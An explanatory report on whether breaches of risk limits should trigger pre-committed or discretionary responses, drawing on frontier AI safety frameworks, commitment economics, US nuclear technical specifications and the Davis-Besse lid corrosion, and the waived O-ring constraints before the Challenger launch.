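# Pre-committed versus discretionary escalation when an AI risk indicator crosses its limit

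## What can follow when an AI risk indicator crosses its limit

A key risk indicator is a measurable signal that an organisation tracks as a proxy for a risk it cannot measure directly. Banks track estimates of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, and nuclear operators track leak rates and coolant pressure. Companies that build the most capable AI models track scores on dangerous-capability tests, which measure how well a model can, for instance, break into a computer network or help a novice develop a biological weapon. Each indicator has a limit (AI companies often call it a threshold) beyond which the organisation should respond. Crossing that limit is called a breach.

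An organisation can decide in advance how it will respond to a breach, for example by shutting down a reactor, stopping a training run or reporting to the regulator. Or it can notify managers, who choose a response at the time. The choice between these approaches matters when stopping has serious drawbacks, because the people in charge then have the strongest reasons to decide that this particular breach does not count.

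AI developers have had written arrangements of this kind only since late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen firms have followed, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies.

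### From a test score to a required safeguard

A limit on a test score means little unless it is derived from a decision about how much risk to accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call this level of risk the risk tolerance. The developer commits not to exceed it, and they prefer to state it as the yearly probability of a given harm. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had set an explicit figure of this sort when the paper was written. Campos and colleagues think that, in principle, regulators should set it.

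They derive a pair of indicators from the tolerance. The key risk indicator measures danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and the key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Each has its own limit. Once the risk indicator crosses its limit, the safeguards must reach the control indicator's limit. Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for language models. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Security levels grade how hard it is for an outsider to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

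Fixing any two of the tolerance, risk limit and control limit determines the third. A developer that keeps the same tolerance but can manage only a lower security level has to accept a risk limit below 60%. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the safeguards are fixed and only capability can vary. Under their stopping rule, therefore, a developer that cannot reach the required control level puts development on hold until it can.

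A breach can also occur when safeguards weaken. Suppose users discover new jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, a month after release. The model is no more capable than before, but its safeguards may now be weaker than its capabilities require. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor both risk and control indicators throughout training and after deployment.

The link between score and harm is the weak point. Campos and colleagues propose that panels of experts estimate it, for example by judging which task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still hard to establish. Most companies don't estimate the link and instead set their limits directly on capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety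 Frameworks* (2025) presents this as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than the amount of computing power used in training.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the same logic without the numbers. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if the safeguards need more time. In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The notes define this more specifically as perhaps a chance above 10% for a college-educated person with $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a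 determined actor would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep such a model, which in practice probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this capability, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as question sets in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the real capability, but doing well doesn't show that a model is close to it. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when the tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. This means that some breaches will, by design, be false alarms.

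According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A declared breach in AI therefore often means the developer is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed, which makes it easier to dispute than a reading on a pressure gauge.

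### Four ways to arrange the consequence

Under the fictional Cybench limit described earlier, what happens when a model in training scores 64% while its developer's security is still below level 3 depends on the design.

With a self-executing stop, software suspends the training run without a human decision. Stock exchanges work this way when a steep fall in prices halts trading, and so do the automatic shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. The stop needs a signal that a machine can read quickly and without interpretation, such as an automated benchmark score. A laboratory study with human volunteers provides far more information about weapons risk, but it takes months, which is too slow for this purpose.

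Under a written duty, such as a licence, a statute or a company policy, people must pause training themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that actors commit themselves when they make going back on a course of action either impossible or significantly costly. A self-executing stop aims to make it impossible, but a written duty relies on the consequences of breaking it, which vary enormously with who wrote the duty. A plant operator that ignores its licence can lose it, whereas a company that ignores its own policy damages its reputation and can usually avoid even that by amending the policy first. Vague wording weakens the consequences further. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one developer for promising "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous".

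Presumptive escalation makes the pause the default but lets someone lift it. Training stops at 64% unless a named person signs a recorded reason for continuing. The override may be a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is unmet. This shifts the burden of argument from the people who want to stop to those who want to continue, who have to make a case and put their names to it.

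Under discretionary escalation, the breach goes to managers, who meet to review the 64% figure, hear from the security and product teams, and decide how to respond. On Karnofsky's reading, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework leaned this way, since it named capability levels but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement.

One organisation can combine these designs. For instance, it may commit to reporting every breach to the board within a day but decide case by case whether to pause. Because reporting a breach and stopping an activity can follow different rules, asking whether "escalation" is automatic is too coarse.

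### The argument for deciding beforehand

The classic argument for committing in advance comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment can end up with a worse result than one who follows a fixed rule, even if both have the same goals and understand the economy perfectly. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best beforehand stops being attractive when it is time to carry it out.

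Their simplest illustration is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there. Once houses are there, though, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government announces that it won't build dams, this achieves nothing unless people believe it will stick to that once the houses are built.

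The mathematics needs only two periods. A policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂ (given by the functions X₁ and X₂), and S measures how well society does. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

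The best plan made in advance sets a longer sum to zero, with this extra term:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The extra term measures how people's expectations of the later policy affect what they do earlier. By the second period they have already acted, so a policymaker choosing afresh has no reason to count that effect.

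Kydland and Prescott say that the problem they describe does not come from short-sightedness. It comes from people acting now on what they expect a decision-maker to do later, so their argument applies to an AI company only where people do this. The clearest example is the company's own staff. If the security team and those who set its budget expect management to continue after a breach, they won't treat the limit as a deadline for reaching level 3 security. When the breach comes, the safeguards haven't been built, a pause would last many months, and continuing seems sensible. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, people build houses there because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist. If everyone had believed the company would pause, the safeguards would have been built earlier and the pause might not have been needed.

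A second, cruder reason to commit is temptation. A manager facing a launch date may give the coming quarter more weight than they would have given it a year earlier. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) models this temptation in household saving and also accounts for the value of discretion.

### The argument for leaving room

No rule can list every case. Halac and Yared, writing about limits on government deficits, argue that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In the Cybench example, the engineers may discover that the test's answers had leaked into the training data, so the 64% reflects memory more than skill. Or they may have a safeguard that is newer than the rule and works as well as level 3 security. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, had moved some way towards this view in *Responsible Scaling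 Policy v3* (2026), writing that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought and can tie a company to measures that do little for safety.

In the model of Amador and colleagues, the value of discretion depends on two quantities, θ and β. A person planning ahead values spending now, c, and saving for later, k, as θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how badly the person needs the money now, which nobody else can observe. When the time comes, the same person values them as θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means stronger temptation. Discretion lets the person act on θ, which helps, but also on temptation, which hurts. If θ can take only a low or a high value, a single fixed choice beats any menu of choices once β falls to the ratio of the low value to the high one. For example, if the high need is 1.25 times the low need, the ratio is 0.8, so discretion has no value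 when temptation reduces the weight on the future by 20% or more.

For the general case, they find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and that under certain conditions this minimum is the only restriction. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) reaches a matching result for central banks. The best rule is a cap on inflation, which tightens as time inconsistency gets worse, until the central bank has no discretion left.

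Neither model is about AI, but both assume that temptation pulls in a known direction, as it surely does at a company with a product to launch. The counterpart of a savings floor would be a minimum response to a breach, which managers could exceed but not weaken. Advocates of discretion tend to overlook that the saving model gives the decision-maker latitude only because nobody else can verify θ. If an outside party could verify it, Amador and colleagues point out, a contract could depend on θ and the temptation would do no harm. An outside tester can check whether answers leaked into the training data, so a rule can provide for that case in advance. Managers who say they have information the rule doesn't account for have a weaker argument for discretion when an outsider can check that information.

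### Five questions for comparing cases

The labels "automatic" and "discretionary" hide most of what decides whether a limit holds. Five questions bring it out.

1. Who declares the breach? A severe consequence puts pressure on the measurement. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that models lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. A strict rule about stopping can leave all the discretion in the hands of whoever reads the test.

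2. What happens if nobody decides anything? Under a default pause, delay keeps the model stopped. Under referral to management, training carries on while the committee asks for more evidence, and an undecided committee has in effect decided.

3. Who can override, and do they bear the cost of stopping? Campos and colleagues want a chief risk officer who takes no risk decisions personally, because senior managers under deadline tend to favour the deadline. But that officer advises and challenges. Whoever holds the power to lift a pause may still be the person whose launch it delays.

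4. Can anyone change the limit or the measure during a breach? Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model because it could not rule out a breach of its "critical" threshold, while rewriting the document that contains the threshold. A limit can also drift without any rewriting. Some developers measure only the risk a model adds to what rivals have already released, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that many small additions, each below the limit, can add up to a large one.

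5. Who outside the organisation learns of the breach, and when? Reputation can restrain a company only if someone outside knows what it did. Karnofsky's 2024 paper allows voluntary commitments an escape clause for the case where a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had attached a condition to such clauses: a developer that invokes one should say so explicitly to its employees, its board and state authorities, and should admit that its scaling is no longer safe.

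## Nuclear reactors: shutdown deadlines fixed in the licence

Nuclear power plants in the United States operate under many pre-committed consequences. Every operating licence includes technical specifications, which set out the equipment that must work, the allowed ranges for pressure and temperature, and how many hours the operator has to respond when a requirement isn't met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, must approve the specifications, and the company running a plant cannot change them on its own.

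### Three layers of limits

The rule behind this system, *Technical specifications* (Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.36), dates from 1968. It separates safety limits, automatic protective settings and limiting conditions for operation.

A safety limit is a bound on a variable, such as the pressure of the cooling water, that protects one of the physical barriers around the radioactive fuel. An operator that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and wait for the NRC to authorise a restart. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, a set of templates for the licences, give the deadlines. In the 2021 edition for Westinghouse reactors, the pressure limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch. An operator that exceeds it while the reactor is running has one hour to bring the pressure down and stop the chain reaction.

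The operator must set automatic devices to correct a problem before a variable reaches its safety limit, for instance by stopping the reactor without waiting for a human decision. The wording is looser if the automatic system is faulty, requiring only that the operator take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown.

Limiting conditions for operation mostly cover the equipment a plant would need in an accident and the operating values its accident calculations assume. They set the lowest level of performance at which the plant may run. An operator that fails to meet one must either shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. A broken backup pump endangers nobody as long as everything else works, so the remedy usually includes time for repair. Limiting conditions therefore take effect while the plant still has a margin of safety, as Karnofsky wants AI commitments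 to do. After the repair, the operator can keep running the plant without asking the NRC.

### One failed diesel, hour by hour

Each limiting condition has a three-column table that lists what has gone wrong (the "condition"), what the crew must do (the "required action") and how long they have to do it (the "completion time").

Emergency diesel generators power the cooling pumps if an accident coincides with a power cut. The Westinghouse template requires a running plant to have four working sources of power: two grid connections and two diesels. Suppose one diesel breaks down at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

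| Deadline | Hours since the breach | What the crew must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 1 | Checked both grid connections (and again every 8 hours) |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | 24 | Shown that the other diesel does not share the fault, or started it as a test |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | 72 | Repaired the broken diesel |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | 78 | If the diesel is still broken, brought the plant to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped and the water still hot |
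| Thursday, 8 p.m. | 84 | Brought the plant to hot shutdown, at a lower temperature |

The 24-hour figure may differ at individual plants. The crew also has to check what depends on the broken diesel. If the diesel would have powered a pump whose twin is already out of service, they have four hours before they must treat both pumps as failed, which starts another deadline. The shutdown deadlines never start if the crew repairs the diesel on Wednesday, and they can stop shutting down if they repair it on Thursday afternoon.

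Further failures shorten the time. The crew has 12 hours to restore either source if one diesel and one grid connection are out, and two hours to restore one diesel if both are out. Losing three of the four sources triggers the general shutdown rule (LCO 3.0.3). For example, if the second diesel and a grid connection also fail at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the crew must start shutting down by 3 p.m. and reach hot standby by 9 p.m., hot shutdown by 3 a.m. on Wednesday, and cold shutdown, with the water below boiling point, by 3 a.m. on Thursday. After repairs, the general rule may no longer apply, but the original 72 hours for the first diesel keep running throughout.

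The general rule also applies when the specifications contain no action for what has gone wrong, which addresses Halac and Yared's objection that no rule can list every case.

The template also blocks some ways of gaining time. If a second diesel fails while the first is out, its failure does not restart the clock and can extend the deadline by at most 24 hours. Plants must also have controls that cap the total time in breach, because a crew could in theory keep the reactor running indefinitely by alternating between faults so that no single deadline expired.

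Human judgement comes in mainly at the start. The clock begins when a senior licensed operator on the shift, who works for the company, determines that the plant does not meet the condition. If the company has missed a scheduled equipment test, the crew may take 24 hours, or one full test interval if that is longer, to run it before declaring a breach, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. Once someone has declared the breach, the shutdown deadline applies without any further decision, and a manager who wants to run the plant past it needs a legal basis for doing so.

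### Legal ways out of a deadline

A licence amendment changes the requirement itself. The operator applies with a safety analysis, and the NRC gives public notice and a chance to request a hearing. If the NRC approves the change, its staff record their reasons in a safety evaluation. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, describes revisions as costly and slow to approve, so they are of little use to a crew with a day left. Industry groups speed up the process by drafting generic changes, which plants can cite in their own applications once the NRC has approved them. Some of these changes lengthen completion times. For example, one NRC template allowed plants with Combustion Engineering reactors to apply for seven days instead of 72 hours to repair part of the system that sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident. However, such extensions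 leave a public record and are normally approved before the breach they will apply to.

A notice of enforcement discretion is faster. It is meant for cases where complying would cause a shutdown or other disruption with no safety benefit. The operator asks the NRC, often by telephone before the deadline passes, not to enforce the deadline for a short, stated period, and then puts the request in writing. Senior NRC managers decide, and the agency publishes its letter. The breach is still unlawful, but the NRC agrees not to act on it. The agency can still penalise any mistake that led to the breach.

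The NRC also exercises enforcement discretion for many plants at once. In 2017 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not comply with a requirement to protect equipment from debris thrown by tornadoes. A general memorandum already covered such violations, and the operator had put compensatory measures in place, so the NRC (2017) took no enforcement action and allowed the reactor to keep running.

The emergency departure rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a crew depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the licence's terms. An operator cannot use it to keep selling electricity. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The plant must tell the NRC within an hour and follow up with a written report. A strict rule needs an exception like this because following it exactly could occasionally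 be more dangerous than departing from it.

Risk-informed completion times leave the decision to the operator but restrict how the operator makes it. A plant with an approved programme can extend the 72-hour limit for a failed diesel generator to as much as 30 days if this is supported by its probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to cause an accident. If something else breaks in the meantime, the crew has at most 12 hours to recalculate the deadline, and the new deadline may already have passed.

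The NRC controls these extensions mostly by regulating how operators assess risk. *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (Richards, Lashley and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the terms that the agency approved in 2023. An operator needs the NRC's permission before it changes how it assesses hazards such as fire or flooding. Before first using a newly developed method, it must send the NRC a report that includes any open findings from peer review and explains how it dealt with them. The NRC's *Affected Technical Specifications* lists the breaches eligible for an extension, which include one failed diesel generator but not two.

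The extra time is meant to depend on something an outsider can verify, as in the contracts that Amador and colleagues describe. However, checking a plant's method is easier than checking every number its engineers put into it.

The NRC decides on licence amendments and enforcement discretion, and it loses no revenue when a reactor shuts down. Events at Davis-Besse in 2001 and 2002 show that this independence does not always remove the pressure to keep a plant running.

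### Davis-Besse: a deadline outside the licence

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several of the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The cracks ran around the nozzles rather than along them, and such a crack can eventually sever a nozzle and let cooling water escape.

In August, the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of similar reactors. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the bulletin asked for plans to inspect the nozzles by 31 December 2001 or a justification for running longer without an inspection. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. NRC bulletins only oblige operators to reply, so the December date, unlike a completion time, was not legally binding.

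FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until its refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* notes that by the end of November, inspections had found nozzle cracks at every other reactor of the same make, and the more dangerous kind at all but one. NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut the plant by 31 December, and on 21 November they sent it to the five commissioners for information. Eight days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office concluded that the plant could run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, such as assigning an additional operator to the control room, and the NRC never issued the order.

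FirstEnergy shut down in mid-February and found cracked nozzles, much as the NRC had predicted. In early March, a nozzle tipped sideways while workers were repairing it. Water leaking through a crack had carried boric acid, which is added to the coolant to help control the reaction, onto the lid. The acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. It was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. GAO writes that if the lining had failed, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had failed too.

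The NRC estimated in May 2004, with large uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. The low end of that range is mid-April 2002, only about two weeks after the end of March, the shutdown date FirstEnergy had first proposed. The NRC therefore gained some valuable time by refusing to wait until then, even though it had given up its own deadline.

### Why the leakage limits did not force a shutdown

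Davis-Besse's licence set two limits on coolant leaks. The plant could lose no more than one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and none through the pressure boundary, which includes the reactor vessel and its lid. If the operator found a leak through the boundary, it had to shut the plant down within 36 hours. Coolant leaked through the lid, probably for years, without either limit triggering a shutdown.

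The one-gallon limit was far too high to catch the leak. Until 1998, the rate of unidentified leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, whose leakage hid the smaller leak in the lid. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level but at most a quarter of the limit. GAO found that the NRC did not pursue the increase aggressively because the rate was well within the limit. The NRC task force reported that, in tests, acid from leaking nozzles could corrode steel at about four inches a year, even when the leak was too small for the existing instruments to measure directly. A low total leak rate therefore did not show that the steel was safe.

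The limit allowed no pressure boundary leakage at all, but the 36-hour shutdown deadline began only when someone found the leak. Finding it meant inspecting the nozzles, and a thorough inspection required a shutdown. The operator could therefore get the evidence that would require a shutdown only by shutting the reactor down first.

Brian Sheron, an NRC official, said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. That is plausible, but the rules gave the company no reason to find out quickly. AI developers are similarly tempted to delay testing if a test result can force a pause but a postponed test cannot.

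There were many other warning signs, but none had a limit. Workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust particles. FirstEnergy turned the cleaning into routine maintenance. NRC inspectors saw most of these signs but did not recognise what they meant. From 2000, a new oversight process kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so inspectors stopped reporting the leakage, which was below its limit. The NRC rated the plant a good performer until the hole was found.

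A limit on the change in the leak rate would have been far more likely to prompt an investigation than a limit on its absolute level. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. But in 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis, commissioned by FirstEnergy for an arbitration with its insurer, which suggested that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, the early signs would have given less warning of the hole itself, and the nearly seven weeks between 31 December and 16 February would have mattered much more.

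### The plant's finances and the burden of proof

An unplanned shutdown would have been expensive, but far cheaper than the long closure that followed. GAO's figures for a routine refuelling stop at Davis-Besse imply that replacement electricity cost roughly half a million dollars a day, on top of the work itself. The damaged lid kept the plant closed until March 2004 and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

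The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the decision in December 2002 and concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General did not allege corruption, but pointed out that reducing unnecessary burdens on operators was one of the NRC's official goals and that in this case it conflicted with timely inspections. In *Notice to Editors*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) quotes the findings in full and answers them on behalf of all five commissioners.

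The Inspector General also described how the December deadline failed to hold. The NRC had chosen it to give plants a practical five months to arrange an inspection, without a calculation to support that particular day. When challenged, the staff could not explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. Nobody could show that a plant with a broken diesel becomes unsafe after exactly 72 hours either. But the 72-hour limit is in the licence, so the operator has to justify exceeding it, whereas the NRC's staff had to defend their date during the dispute.

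A related finding was that the NRC seemed to have informally required "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its legal standard allowed it to act when it lacked reasonable assurance that the public was safe. According to GAO, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty.

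Meserve called most of the Inspector General's report "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He denied that money had outweighed safety, and noted that the report itself recorded the relevant staff's unanimous agreement that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. The bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The cracks FirstEnergy eventually found were within the range the staff had predicted. The staff had not known about the corrosion, and Meserve thought it unfair to judge them by it.

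Meserve also said that without known leakage through the pressure boundary, the staff could not have based a shutdown order on a violation of the technical specifications. They had meant to base it on the lack of reasonable assurance, and he had "no doubt" that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. But the head of the reactor office had told the Inspector General that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve replied that no senior member of staff remembered the office head raising such doubts.

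The Commission has a fair point about hindsight, since the decision concerned cracked nozzles and the prediction about them was right. But GAO's review casts doubt on whether the decision was sound when the NRC made it. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used its guidance on licence amendments. The staff first found that several of the safety factors in that guidance were not met, and never clearly explained what changed. GAO's consultants judged the NRC's estimate of the accident risk too low, yet even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. The NRC took more than a year to publish its reasons. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented them earlier and should have understood FirstEnergy's precautions more clearly.

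This evidence doesn't prove that the company's finances determined the decision, but without a written record from the time, the NRC could not convincingly show otherwise. That is a good reason to require anyone who lifts a consequence to record why before the consequence lapses.

The NRC also had to rely on what the company told it. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million under a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to the NRC. The case concerned false statements its employees made to the agency in autumn 2001 while arguing for the delay.

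GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance and define a process for deciding when to shut down a plant. The NRC declined, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

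## The space shuttle: waived limits before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts to faults it had already seen on many flights. Hot gas leaking through a booster joint destroyed Challenger on 28 January 1986. Insulating foam damaged Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Both faults breached written requirements. NASA set its own limits and granted its own waivers, unlike the operator of a nuclear plant.

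### Three kinds of limit

Accounts of the accidents often run together three kinds of rule.

Launch commit criteria are conditions that the launch team checks during the countdown, such as wind speed or the distance to the nearest thunderstorm. Some are firm, while others are advisory and only require the team to discuss a breach.

A launch constraint is an unsolved problem that blocks flights. Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, defined the term in a 1980 letter. Any open problem with a critical part counted as a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had good grounds to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight.

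A NASA design rule required most shuttle systems to survive the failure of any one part. NASA rated a part "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and flying with such a part required a critical-item waiver. The 1977 text of the design rule exempted the heat shield, which later failed on Columbia.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Launch commit criteria | None covered the temperature of the booster joints | Not at issue |
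| Launch constraint | Imposed in July 1985, waived for six flights, then marked closed | Managers declined to open the equivalent, an "In-Flight Anomaly", in October 2002 |
| Critical-item waiver | Granted in March 1983 because the joint lacked a reliable backup seal | No waiver; managers classed foam loss as an "accepted risk" |

### O-ring erosion and the waiver of 1983

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the fault back to the 1970s. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test by Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, showed that pressure bent the joint open, which could lift the second ring off its seat. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable,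 but Thiokol disagreed and kept it.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the readiness review for the next flight.

In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. A headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this launch could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, had assumed that both seals would work in most cases. NASA flew 20 missions under that waiver, ending with Challenger's final flight.

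Damage to two joints in February 1984 led Thiokol to work out how much erosion the joint could stand. It calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5%. Marshall's problem report said that erosion might recur but was "not a constraint to future launches", although the 1980 definition treated a problem that might well recur on the next flight as a constraint.

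In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Soot got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol reported that the cold had made such leaks more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's managers reviewed an 18-page version of its analysis, which was cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature by the time it reached headquarters.

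### A constraint waived six times

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, more than twice the latest predicted maximum, and had begun to erode the second O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on all later flights, then waived it for each of the next six.

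Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting data at the readiness review to show that the latest damage was within past experience and that earlier analysis still held. The written definition was stricter and required grounds to conclude that the problem would not occur. NASA's procedures also required Marshall to report constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but they never heard of this one. Each waiver covered one flight, so Mulloy had to renew it every time. This was easy because he had imposed the constraint, was responsible for the boosters' readiness and could lift the constraint alone.

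Marshall blamed the April failure on a leak test at too low a pressure, which had let putty in the joint hide a faulty ring. To fix this, it doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through. Nozzle joints showed damage on 56% of flights at the previous pressure and 88% at the new one. Both Thiokol and Marshall knew that the test could cause erosion.

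Thiokol's Brian Russell said that in December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, although a fix was still far off. Asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but that the staff who ran the tracking system mistakenly entered the problem as closed. They did so on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. The constraint therefore never came up at the final reviews, and no seventh waiver was recorded for the flight.

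### The night before Challenger's launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a telephone conference, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony. The main session began at 8:45 p.m.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber O-rings would be stiffer and slower to close the gap as the joint opened. In the company's tests, an O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

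Mulloy objected that there was no launch commit criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. He said that such a limit might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. The senior manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol supported the launch.

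Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, the managers felt they had to prove the boosters would fail, and they could not. NRC staff seem to have faced the same reversed burden of proof over Davis-Besse. No safety representative took part in the Thiokol discussion because, the Commission notes, nobody had thought to invite one.

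Since no written limit covered the joints, the dispute stayed at Marshall's level. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about rough weather at sea, which breached an advisory launch criterion and could have made NASA lose the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy reasoned that the cold violated no criterion and so needed no waiver. The next morning an ice crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that failed, but did not report it because no criterion covered surface temperature.

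Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke up 73 seconds later. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit.

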